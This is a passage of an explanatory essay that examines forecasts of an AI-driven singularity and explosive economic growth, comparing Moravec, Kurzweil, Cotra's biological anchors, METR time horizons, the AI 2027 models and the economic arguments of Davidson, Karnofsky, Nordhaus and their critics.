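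| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | 2020s, or about 2030 |

Moravec's date slipped by about 45 years over a 24-year period, although computing kept getting cheaper on schedule. He raised his threshold 100-fold and cut his budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of about three million. Together these changes add 28 doublings, which take 42 years at 18 months each. Nearly all of the slippage therefore came from his own decisions about how much computing power a mind needs and how much anyone would pay for it.

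Several supercomputers passed the 1988 threshold ahead of schedule, performing more than 10 trillion operations per second by the early 2000s. In 2004, Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. None of these machines came close to human intelligence. Moravec replies that roboticists could not use them, and that AI improves only as fast as its researchers get better hardware.

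In Hanson and Moravec (1998), Hanson asked whose hardware this meant. He pointed out that if progress depends on the median researcher's computer, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. The question mattered because Moravec had assumed that nobody would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person. AI companies now build giant data centres to train their models, so a threshold based on a $1,000 computer is no longer the obvious one.

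### Kurzweil's route to 2045

Kurzweil's list of turning points gave no date, but his figures for computing power did. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he reported that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. To describe this he used a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the formula

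calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil argues that better computers help people learn how to build still better ones, which alone would make computing power grow exponentially. He adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, so the growth rate itself rises.

Kurzweil's double exponential curve grows faster than an exponential but never reaches infinity. In one version of his model, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the size. He knew that a growth rate rising with a power of the size would give a true mathematical singularity, but he rejected it because matter and energy seem to be finite and because the double exponential fit his data.

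He put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second, which he thought enough to reproduce what each region does. On his formula, $1,000 buys that much in 2023. But this was not yet the singularity, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he got from there to 2045:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will be spending $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will add at least 10^26 calculations per second.
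3. All living human brains together also perform about 10^26.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26, so each year's new machines will have a billion times the power of all human brains.

Kurzweil calls the fourth step the singularity because he thinks the changes of the early 2030s will not be profound enough. AI Impacts objects that the choice of a billion is unexplained. A year in which machines add as much computing power as all of humanity has would already seem disruptive. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil never measures how fast software improves. He accepts that hardware is not enough and expects brain research to supply the software, but says only that this research is growing exponentially. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* adds that he seems to have picked technologies that fit his law and left out many that didn't.

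The date depends heavily on the factor of a billion, which equals thirty doublings. Fitting them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s requires a doubling about every five or six months, much faster than the record since 2005. Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives a doubling time of about 16 months and reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. His old formula predicted an increase of about 220,000 times by 2023, which was too high by a factor of 20. Doubling times were supposed to keep shrinking from the one year he gave in 2005, but they have grown longer.

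Thirty doublings at 16 months each take 40 years, so the billionfold advantage would arrive in the early 2070s unless people also spent much more on computing. Kurzweil still keeps the 2045 date, along with his forecast that an AI will pass a strict Turing test by 2029. But he has changed the threshold he used in 2005. He now describes 2045 as the time when people who have connected their brains to computers will have extended their minds millions of times over.

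### An error of a factor of 1,000

Kurzweil also gave a higher figure, 10^19 calculations per second, for simulating the details of every neuron and connection in the brain. This is 1,000 times his usual figure, or about ten doublings, so using it delays the date by about ten doubling times.

| Doubling time | Delay if the threshold is 1,000 times higher | Delay if it is a million times higher |
|---|---|---|
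| 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 16 months | 13 years | 27 years |
| 24 months | 20 years | 40 years |

On Kurzweil's 2005 curve, where the doublings speed up, the delay is between eight and nine years, from 2023 to 2031.

An enormous error in the threshold therefore seldom moves the date out of the century, though it can easily make a forecast of the year wrong. An error about how long the trend will last is worse. If the doubling time lengthened to five years, ten more doublings would take half a century. Moravec recalled that engineers had warned in the mid-1970s, just before progress sped up, that chips were close to their limits. He said similar warnings had returned in 1996. That record is a reason to distrust such warnings, but it can't show that chips have no limit.

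### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a much more detailed forecast of this kind, a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which, according to Open Philanthropy, she defined as AI that raises growth in gross world product to 20–30% a year.

Moravec and Kurzweil asked how much computing power it takes to run something like a brain, while Cotra asked how much it takes to train an AI model and when a developer could afford that. She measured training in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a transformative model, so she used six comparisons with biology, called "anchors", and gave each a weight. The table follows Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to her report.

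| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with brain-like processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
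| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six numbers are far too low. The horizon in three of the rows is roughly how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change has made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but may take years for one that runs a company. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

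For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode worm. This anchor is ten trillion times larger than the lifetime anchor, a difference of 43 doublings.

Cotra then projected when developers could afford each amount. She assumed that

- the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold
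- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country
- better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor

Cotra combined the anchors with these trends and got an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the model was probably too confident about early dates, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it underestimated the chance of having transformative AI by later in the century, because researchers would probably have found other routes to it by then.

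In 2022, she moved her median to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2050 to about 60%.

### Measured growth against Cotra's assumptions

Cotra assumed growth rates that turned out to be too low. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on a report card in which John Crox compared her assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra assumed they would improve by about 30% a year. Researchers multiply the two to get "effective compute", which grew about 10.7-fold a year.

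Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP, or roughly 300 billion times as much effective compute.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from | Medium anchor within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | Cotra's three trends after 2025, multiplied together | About 2050 |
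| 3.6-fold | Astral Codex Ten's figure for what Cotra expected | About 2041 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's measurements | About 2031 |

The first row agrees well with Cotra's median of 2052. The second doesn't, so Astral Codex Ten probably overstates the growth she expected in the long run. She did expect training compute to rise rapidly until 2025, but then to slow down. The third row is close to the 2030 date Crox got when he put the measured trends into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson.

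The largest error was in the efficiency of algorithms, and Cotra had said that she spent the least time on it. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability. But AlexNet's performance was an easy target by then, and Astral Codex Ten reports later research showing that efficiency improves much faster on harder tasks.

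Several recent estimates agree with the threefold figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, or roughly a threefold to fourfold gain a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a far larger yearly gain for 2023 to 2025, between 16-fold and 60-fold. It measures how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing ability falls, and it counts improvements made after the main training run. Developers who catch up can learn from the leaders, so the leaders' own gain may be much smaller. If efficiency at the frontier had grown 16-fold a year since 2023, the medium anchor would be within reach in about 2028 instead of 2031.

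Critics of the original report had identified part of the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a seemingly complicated model depended on one or two guesses, and mentioned the efficiency forecast almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it treated important rates as fixed numbers instead of ranges. The retrospective supports both of them, since Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

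Astral Codex Ten nevertheless counts the report as a success for this kind of forecasting, because correcting two rates is enough to produce a date that "matches the current vibes". This is a weak test because it compares one forecast with other people's forecasts, as nobody has yet built transformative AI. The measurements show that Cotra's trends were too slow, but don't establish 3 × 10^34 FLOP as the right threshold.

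The threshold matters less under the faster trend. The gap between the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor is 34 years at Cotra's 2.4-fold annual growth, but less than 13 years at 10.7-fold. If growth that fast depends on ever larger budgets, though, it can't last long enough to reach the highest anchors, because spending on training cannot outgrow the economy for decades.

### The length of task an AI can finish

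Effective compute measures the inputs to an AI system, while METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and estimates the task length at which each system succeeds half the time. This length is the system's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the AI itself takes.

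According to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), METR first found that the horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newer measurements show faster doubling. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected an error that had raised the values of recent models by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter horizon that requires success 80% of the time.

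Dating the Singularity from this trend also requires a threshold. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that AI research might start speeding up substantially once AI systems can do month-long tasks. It put that point four years away, assuming a doubling time of 170 days and 80% reliability. The next table uses the easier 50% standard and starts from the horizon of about 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. It counts a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

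| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 196 days | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |

These dates are all in the near future because the horizon has only four to seven doublings left, whereas Cotra's medium anchor was 38 doublings away in 2020. The main uncertainty is what the horizon means. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much of the work in a real company. A 50% success rate is also far too low for many jobs. Astral Codex Ten reports that one group of forecasters thinks AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself, but warns that the equivalent on METR's scale could be very different.

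METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours", so METR could not say how far above 16 hours the model was. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to pay people to spend days or weeks on each one. Forecasters therefore have the least reliable measurements for the months in which they would most like to check whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down.

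The trend may also depend on inputs that will not keep growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues that growth in computing power probably drove most of the trend, both directly and by letting researchers run more experiments. In its model, if computing power grows more slowly, so do time horizons, unless AI takes over enough research to speed up its own progress.

### When each doubling takes 10% less time

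An exponential trend gets a finite date of its own if each doubling is shorter than the last. Suppose that the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

| Doubling | Time taken | Complete after | Complete after, with no speed-up | Horizon compared with the start |
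|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 5th | 2.6 months | 16 months | 20 months | 32 times |
| 10th | 1.5 months | 26 months | 40 months | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 16 days | 35 months | 80 months | 1 million times |
| 30th | 6 days | 38 months | 120 months | 1 billion times |
| 50th | 17 hours | 39.8 months | 200 months | 1 million billion times |

This is the same hyperbola that Roodman and Kremer used, with a growth exponent B of about 0.15. Growth accelerates much more weakly than with Roodman's exponent of 0.55, but it starts at about 700% a year instead of 3%, so the singularity is still only a few years away.

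The date depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the last, which is very hard to measure. If each doubling takes 5% less time, all the doublings together take 80 months. At 2% they take almost 17 years, at 1% they take 33 years, and at zero the curve never reaches infinity. METR's doubling times do fall, from 196 days over the whole series to 89 days since 2024. But a single change of pace would produce the same two numbers, and Astral Codex Ten identifies just one, around 2024, when developers began to let models use more computation on each answer. Garfinkel found the same ambiguity in the population record.

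An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. An AI that could do at least half of all tasks, no matter how long they take a person, would have an infinite horizon on METR's definition without being infinitely capable. It is also plausible that each doubling will take less time than the last. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require new skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, but an AI that can already work well for a year may need few new skills to work for two. We can't infer from this whether each doubling should be 10% shorter or 2%.

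### The dispute over AI 2027

The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, included a curve of this kind. In the scenario, AI systems take over coding early in 2027, speed up AI research, and become superintelligent about a year later. A supplement used two models to estimate when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, and their medians were 2027 and 2028. One of the models extended METR's time horizons and gave a large weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

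The forecasters thought that as AI systems became more general, each doubling of the horizon would require a smaller increase in effective compute. The acceleration therefore came from their judgement about how abilities develop, not from a measured trend or an assumption that computing power itself would accelerate.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the physicist who blogs as titotal argued that neither the theory nor the data justified the curve, and that a graph the AI 2027 team had circulated did not show the curve in their model. He also objected that the answer hardly depended on how capable AI systems were at the start. This follows from the arithmetic above, where the curve reaches infinity in 40 months from any starting horizon.

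An AI's starting horizon affects the date much less if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before than if all doublings take equally long. For example, one AI might start with a horizon of 15 minutes and another with a horizon of one second, which is 900 times shorter. If the first doubling takes 4 months for both and later doublings shorten by 10% each time, the first AI reaches month-long tasks after 25 months and the second after 35, a gap of ten months. If every doubling took 4 months, the gap would be more than three years.

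The modellers could answer that they chose the 10% for AI systems as capable as those of 2025 and would not have used it for a system that fails after one second. That is reasonable, but it means that the assumption about acceleration, rather than METR's data, determines most of the result.

Eli Lifland, who was responsible for most of the timelines work, accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but still thought that shrinking doubling times were plausible. When the scenario came out, his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, because he allowed for factors missing from the model and errors in its method. His median for AI that outperforms top human experts was 2031, and he moved it to 2033 in July 2025, after the corrections.

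The year in the title came from the lead author's own estimate rather than from the model. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that 2027 was roughly Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team started writing. His median had moved later by the time of publication, but everyone on the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland described the timelines forecast as mainly an explanation of their reasoning. Titotal's criticisms therefore count more against the mathematical support the team offered for its date than against the date itself, which rested on Kokotajlo's view that AI was already good at most things except long tasks.

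The group has since replaced the model. The new one forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would keep using to write code even if the alternative was to fire its human programmers. The modellers use METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system needs, and then project when a company will have that much. This resembles Cotra's method, but uses task lengths instead of comparisons with brains and worms. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

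## The case that it will be this century: Davidson, Karnofsky and their critics

We may be able to predict from trends in task length when AI will be able to do a month's work, but not how such AI would affect the world economy. Cotra thought it about 80% likely that AI would transform the economy by 2100, and her colleague Tom Davidson wanted to know whether economics gives a good reason to dismiss such a high probability. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks whether explosive growth, above 30% a year, is plausible before 2100, without trying to predict the year.

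### Two trends and one theory

Income per person in the United States, a proxy for the countries with the best technology, has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years. But growth in world output has sped up over ten thousand years. By Davidson's figures, it took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and a little over 150 years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the next tenfold rise came faster still, growth would reach 30% a year within decades.

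Davidson thinks one theory explains both trends. Growth accelerated while Kremer's loop of people and ideas was working, and stopped accelerating in the leading countries after the demographic transition broke the loop around 1880. Since then, the number of researchers has grown only fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which keeps growth steady.

Without advanced AI, the same theory predicts that growth will slow. The United Nations expects population growth to fall this century, so the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too. Davidson was surprised by how hard it is to justify the usual forecast of steady growth. In most models that explain technological progress, growth stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value. He found one exception, in which new companies keep diluting research spending at just the rate needed to hold growth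 steady. But in that model, output would become infinite if the law banned new companies.

The most obvious objection is that 30% is far above any growth rate on record. No country has grown by more than about 10% a year, even while catching up with richer ones. Davidson answers that the same reasoning would have ruled out 0.3% growth in 5000 BCE and 3% growth in 1750. This is a good reply to the claim that growth can never leave its past range, but it gives only two examples of a tenfold rise, and the first depends on the ancient figures that Garfinkel criticised.

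### What AI would have to replace

In Davidson's simplest case, a robot can do any job for less than a human worker costs. Total labour is then human labour plus AI labour, and businesses can use their profits to buy more AI labour. More output then leads to more workers and researchers, as it did before 1880.

Economists describe the same condition with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can take the place of workers. If it is above 1, enough machines can replace any worker. If it is below 1, workers remain essential, and extra machines eventually add almost nothing to output. The table shows an economy that starts with equal contributions from capital and labour, then adds capital while the number of workers and the technology stay the same.

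| Capital multiplied by | Output if elasticity is 0.8 | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 times | 3.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 1,000 | 8.3 times | 32 times | 96 times |
| 1 million | 14 times | 1,000 times | 42,000 times |

With an elasticity of 0.8, output can never rise more than 16-fold, however many machines there are. With an elasticity of 1.25, output can keep growing through investment alone, and better technology makes that growth accelerate.

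In the extreme case where machines do everything, output is proportional to capital. The growth rate is then output per unit of capital, times the share of output that people reinvest, minus the rate at which machines wear out. If machines produced goods equal to their own value each year, 40% of those goods became new machines, and 10% of the old machines wore out, the economy would grow by 30% a year.

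Davidson concludes that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in producing goods and services, doing research and putting new technology to use. His rough threshold is a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely. He expects such an AI to solve the remaining problems in robotics quickly, though he doesn't argue for this in the report.

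Growth could still fail to accelerate if ideas get harder to find. Davidson cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that puts φ, which measures how past discoveries affect new ones, at −2.1. He replies that output would buy AI researchers as well as AI workers, so research effort could grow fast enough to compensate. This happens if inputs in fixed supply, such as land, earn less than 1/(1 − φ) of all income, or 32% when φ is −2.1. Kremer's generous figure for land's share, one third, is just above that limit, and his lower figure, one tenth, is well below it. Davidson's reply therefore holds for a modern economy unless some scarce resource becomes much more valuable as AI spreads.

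### From 3.5% to 30%

Roodman's model predicts that growth will return to its curve at once, however far behind it has fallen. Davidson therefore built another model that starts from the current growth rate. It randomly picks one of the changes in the growth rate that occurred each time output rose by 60% in the past, applies it to the current rate, and repeats. It gives recent changes more weight than ancient ones.

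The growth rate has risen by about 40% on average with each doubling of output. The table applies this average to 3.5%, Davidson's figure for growth over the twenty years before he wrote.

| Doubling of output | Growth rate | Complete after |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.5% a year | 20 years |
| 2nd | 4.9% | 34 years |
| 3rd | 6.9% | 44 years |
| 4th | 9.6% | 51 years |
| 5th | 13% | 56 years |
| 6th | 19% | 60 years |
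| 7th | 26% | 63 years |
| 8th | 37% | 65 years |

Counting from 2020, growth passes 30% in about 2083. That is 40 years after 2043, the median in Roodman's model for the first year of explosive growth, and matches the delay Davidson reports. Davidson trusts this model more than Roodman's, but he thinks it overcorrects, because growth should return at least part of the way to its older trend.

The later date is barely within this century. If growth were still 3.5% in 2037, the same seven doublings would last until 2100. The model also assumes that more output leads to more people, which Davidson himself says stopped being true around 1880. It can therefore describe the future only if AI takes the place of the additional people.

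### How Davidson gets to 30%

In the main part of his report, Davidson says only that the chance of explosive growth this century is above 10%. In an appendix, he gives a best guess of about 30% that income per person will grow by over 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100.

| Step | Davidson's estimate |
|---|---|
| Someone develops a virtual worker by 2080 | 45% |
| AI like this tends to cause explosive growth | 80% |
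| No unexpected bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
| All three | 27% |

Davidson adds a 2% chance of explosive growth by some other route if there is no such AI, and rounds the total up. AI that arrives by 2080 would leave two decades for growth to build before the end of the century. He gives slow growth, below 1.5% a year per person, a chance of about 40%, which makes it more likely than an explosion. These numbers are not firm, and he writes that on a different day he might have put the chance of an explosion as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

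The only row with a date comes from forecasts of AI. Davidson gave most of the weight to Cotra's method, but used a more cautious 50% in place of her 70%. He gave the rest to a survey of AI researchers and to one of his own reports, which used earlier technologies as a guide. The record of ten thousand years of economic growth affects only the second row, where it is one reason to trust the growth models. Someone who has become more confident about AI since 2021 should raise the first number, but even raising it to 100% would bring the total only to 60%.

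Economists who forecast growth to 2100 were much more sceptical. In the survey that Davidson cites, their average forecast was 2.1% a year per person, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. A single decade of 30% growth would raise the eighty-year average to about 5%, even with 2% growth in every other year, so they thought even a brief explosion unlikely. Davidson points out that the economists saw data only from 1900 onwards, that the survey did not mention AI, and that they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. These limitations weaken the survey as evidence, but they do not show that the economists would otherwise have given different forecasts.

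### Karnofsky's argument that growth can't last

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used Davidson's and Roodman's work in a 2021 blog series called *Most Important Century*. He argues that this century could be the most important in human history because people may build AI that automates science and technology. One objection is that this would break a long pattern of steady growth, so the claim needs exceptionally strong evidence. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky answers that the steady growth is itself exceptional and cannot last:

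1. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years.
2. After 8,200 years, or 234 doublings, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size.
3. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time.
4. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's whole world economy.

Growth must therefore slow down, collapse, or speed up and reach its limits sooner.

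Some readers objected that people could keep improving the quality of life without using more material. Karnofsky addresses this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He had already allowed that future technology might support that much value per atom, but only by changing human life far more than all of history has. So even if growth continued at 2%, the world would not stay much as it is.

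Others accepted the calculation but thought a limit thousands of years away had little bearing on the present. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky says he tries to view history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom the current rate of growth has only just started. The present does look unusual from that perspective, but so do the next eighty centuries. If steady growth were equally likely to end in any of the 82 centuries before his limit, the chance of it ending in this one would be only 1.2%.

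Waste heat sets a closer limit. If energy use kept growing by 2% a year, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, according to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, which concludes that physical growth will end within a century or two. That raises the chance of a change this century, but the change would be a slowdown. Economic output could also keep growing for a while after energy use stopped growing.

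Karnofsky introduces the piece as the start of a case that "we live in a remarkable century, not just a remarkable era". The calculation supports only the claim about the era. It is a good answer to people who treat 2% growth as natural, but the case for this century depends on the rest of the series, mainly on forecasts of AI.

### If growth came in steps

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky also considers how his argument would change if Garfinkel were right that growth has not accelerated continuously. He takes the main alternative to be a series of separate eras, and notes that Hanson's forecast, which is based on such eras, also has growth speeding up enormously within about a century. Even if the next era had a "slow" doubling time of two years and lasted twenty doublings, it would end after forty years. Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason to expect eras to follow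 a regular pattern.

He concludes that his argument would be somewhat weaker but would still hold. Growth models would still imply that full automation leads to explosive growth, whatever happened in the Middle Ages, and past jumps in growth would still count against assuming that growth will stay as it is. He seems right about the models, but he does not discuss the possibility that growth has only really accelerated once, with industrialization, which would leave no pattern to extend.

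### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus (2015) looked for early signs of a singularity in American economic data. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* begins with a model in which information technology gradually replaces labour. As Hanson describes it in *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth accelerates in this model even though innovation never speeds up, because capital makes up a growing share of the economy.

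If the world were on this path, several statistics should already be changing. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reports these results:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Investment goods get cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate | No |
| The capital stock rises rapidly compared with output | No |
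| Capital's share of national income rises | Yes, slowly |

In the 2015 version, the data contradicted four of six predictions. By Davidson's count, five of the seven tests in the version published in 2021 show no movement towards explosive growth. The other two show movement so slow that a simple extrapolation puts explosive growth around 2100. Data on information technology alone are slightly more favourable, but still don't suggest an explosion within a few decades.

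These tests are useful because they could have given the opposite result, whereas a curve fitted to the past is sure to resemble it. However, the data end in 2014, and Nordhaus calls his conclusion tentative. The tests can also detect an acceleration only after it has begun to change the economy. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 because of them, but hardly changed it for 2050 to 2100.

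### The tasks that machines can't do

Automation has been going on for more than a century without making growth accelerate. In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones offered an explanation, which Davidson discusses. If every task is essential, growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. In Davidson's example, a machine can make bread and cheese as fast as anyone likes, but if a person has to put the sandwiches together, they come out no faster than that person can work. Farming followed this pattern. It became so productive that it is now a small part of output in rich countries, so further improvements barely affect growth.

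Even so, the economy can grow a great deal before a bottleneck takes effect. Suppose the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, machines do all the tasks they can at almost no cost, and everyone moves into the remaining jobs.

| Share of today's work that still needs people | Largest possible rise in output | Time to reach it at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 9 years |
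| 1% | 100 times | 18 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 26 years |

Growth of 30% a year for ten years multiplies output almost 14-fold. On these assumptions, Davidson's explosion is possible only if people are still needed for less than about 7% of today's work. Even an AI that did nine tenths of all work would fall just short.

Growth also depends on the pace of automation. If machines take over half of the remaining tasks every year, output in this example doubles every year, which is very fast but only exponential. If they take over half in the first year, two thirds of the rest in the second and three quarters of what is left in the third, output doubles, then triples, then quadruples. In that case growth accelerates, even though some work always remains for people.

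Some tasks may resist automation because customers want a person to do them, as with carers, athletes and priests. Davidson doubts that this would stop an explosion worldwide, since any group of people without this preference could grow much faster than the rest. He also expects that AI able to do most mental work would put enormous effort into automating what was left. Aghion and his coauthors consider a case in which AI automates all research but people still have to produce the goods, and growth slows if φ is negative. Davidson answers that automated researchers would learn to automate the production of goods. His case for explosive growth relies heavily on this step, which can't be tested against any historical example.

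*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how research in one industry helps research in another. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, the economy reached a singularity within six years when AI fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They found that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. But the six years begin only after AI has taken over all software research, so the result does little to show when an explosion would come.

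### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* criticises a stronger claim, that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are far more intelligent than people. He doubts that this acceleration could last long enough, because ideas get harder to find, slow steps hold up the whole process and physical resources run short. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in what computers can do, as in chess.

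That last point barely weakens Davidson's argument, which doesn't need AI to be much more intelligent than people. A very large number of cheap virtual workers of ordinary ability would be enough. But bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas threaten both claims. Thorstad is also right that a few years of rapid progress don't justify assuming it will continue, and the replies to him mostly show that an explosion is possible under certain conditions.

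Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar judgement in their 2023 review of the arguments. They assess nine objections to explosive growth and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They find such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but don't think anyone should be highly confident of it. They are mainly uncertain about how strictly governments will regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks will matter, how quickly automation can happen, and how valuable superhuman abilities would be.

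### Is the loop closing?

By 2026, AI companies were using their own models for much of their research, so economists could begin to estimate how strong the feedback is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or computing power. Good had thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In their model, it follows only if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

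- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster
- how much a more capable AI adds to research effort
- how much better algorithms add to the AI's capabilities

They put the first number at about 1, because algorithms and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They base the third on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises the score by about 6.5 points. To sustain the acceleration, those 6.5 points must therefore also raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

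Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models to see how close AI is to this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the increase would be only 4% a point.

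The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a recent estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that figure is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the engineers' 9% would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

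Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, so an average since early 2025 probably understates it. In a July 2026 note published by METR (2026), two of the coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

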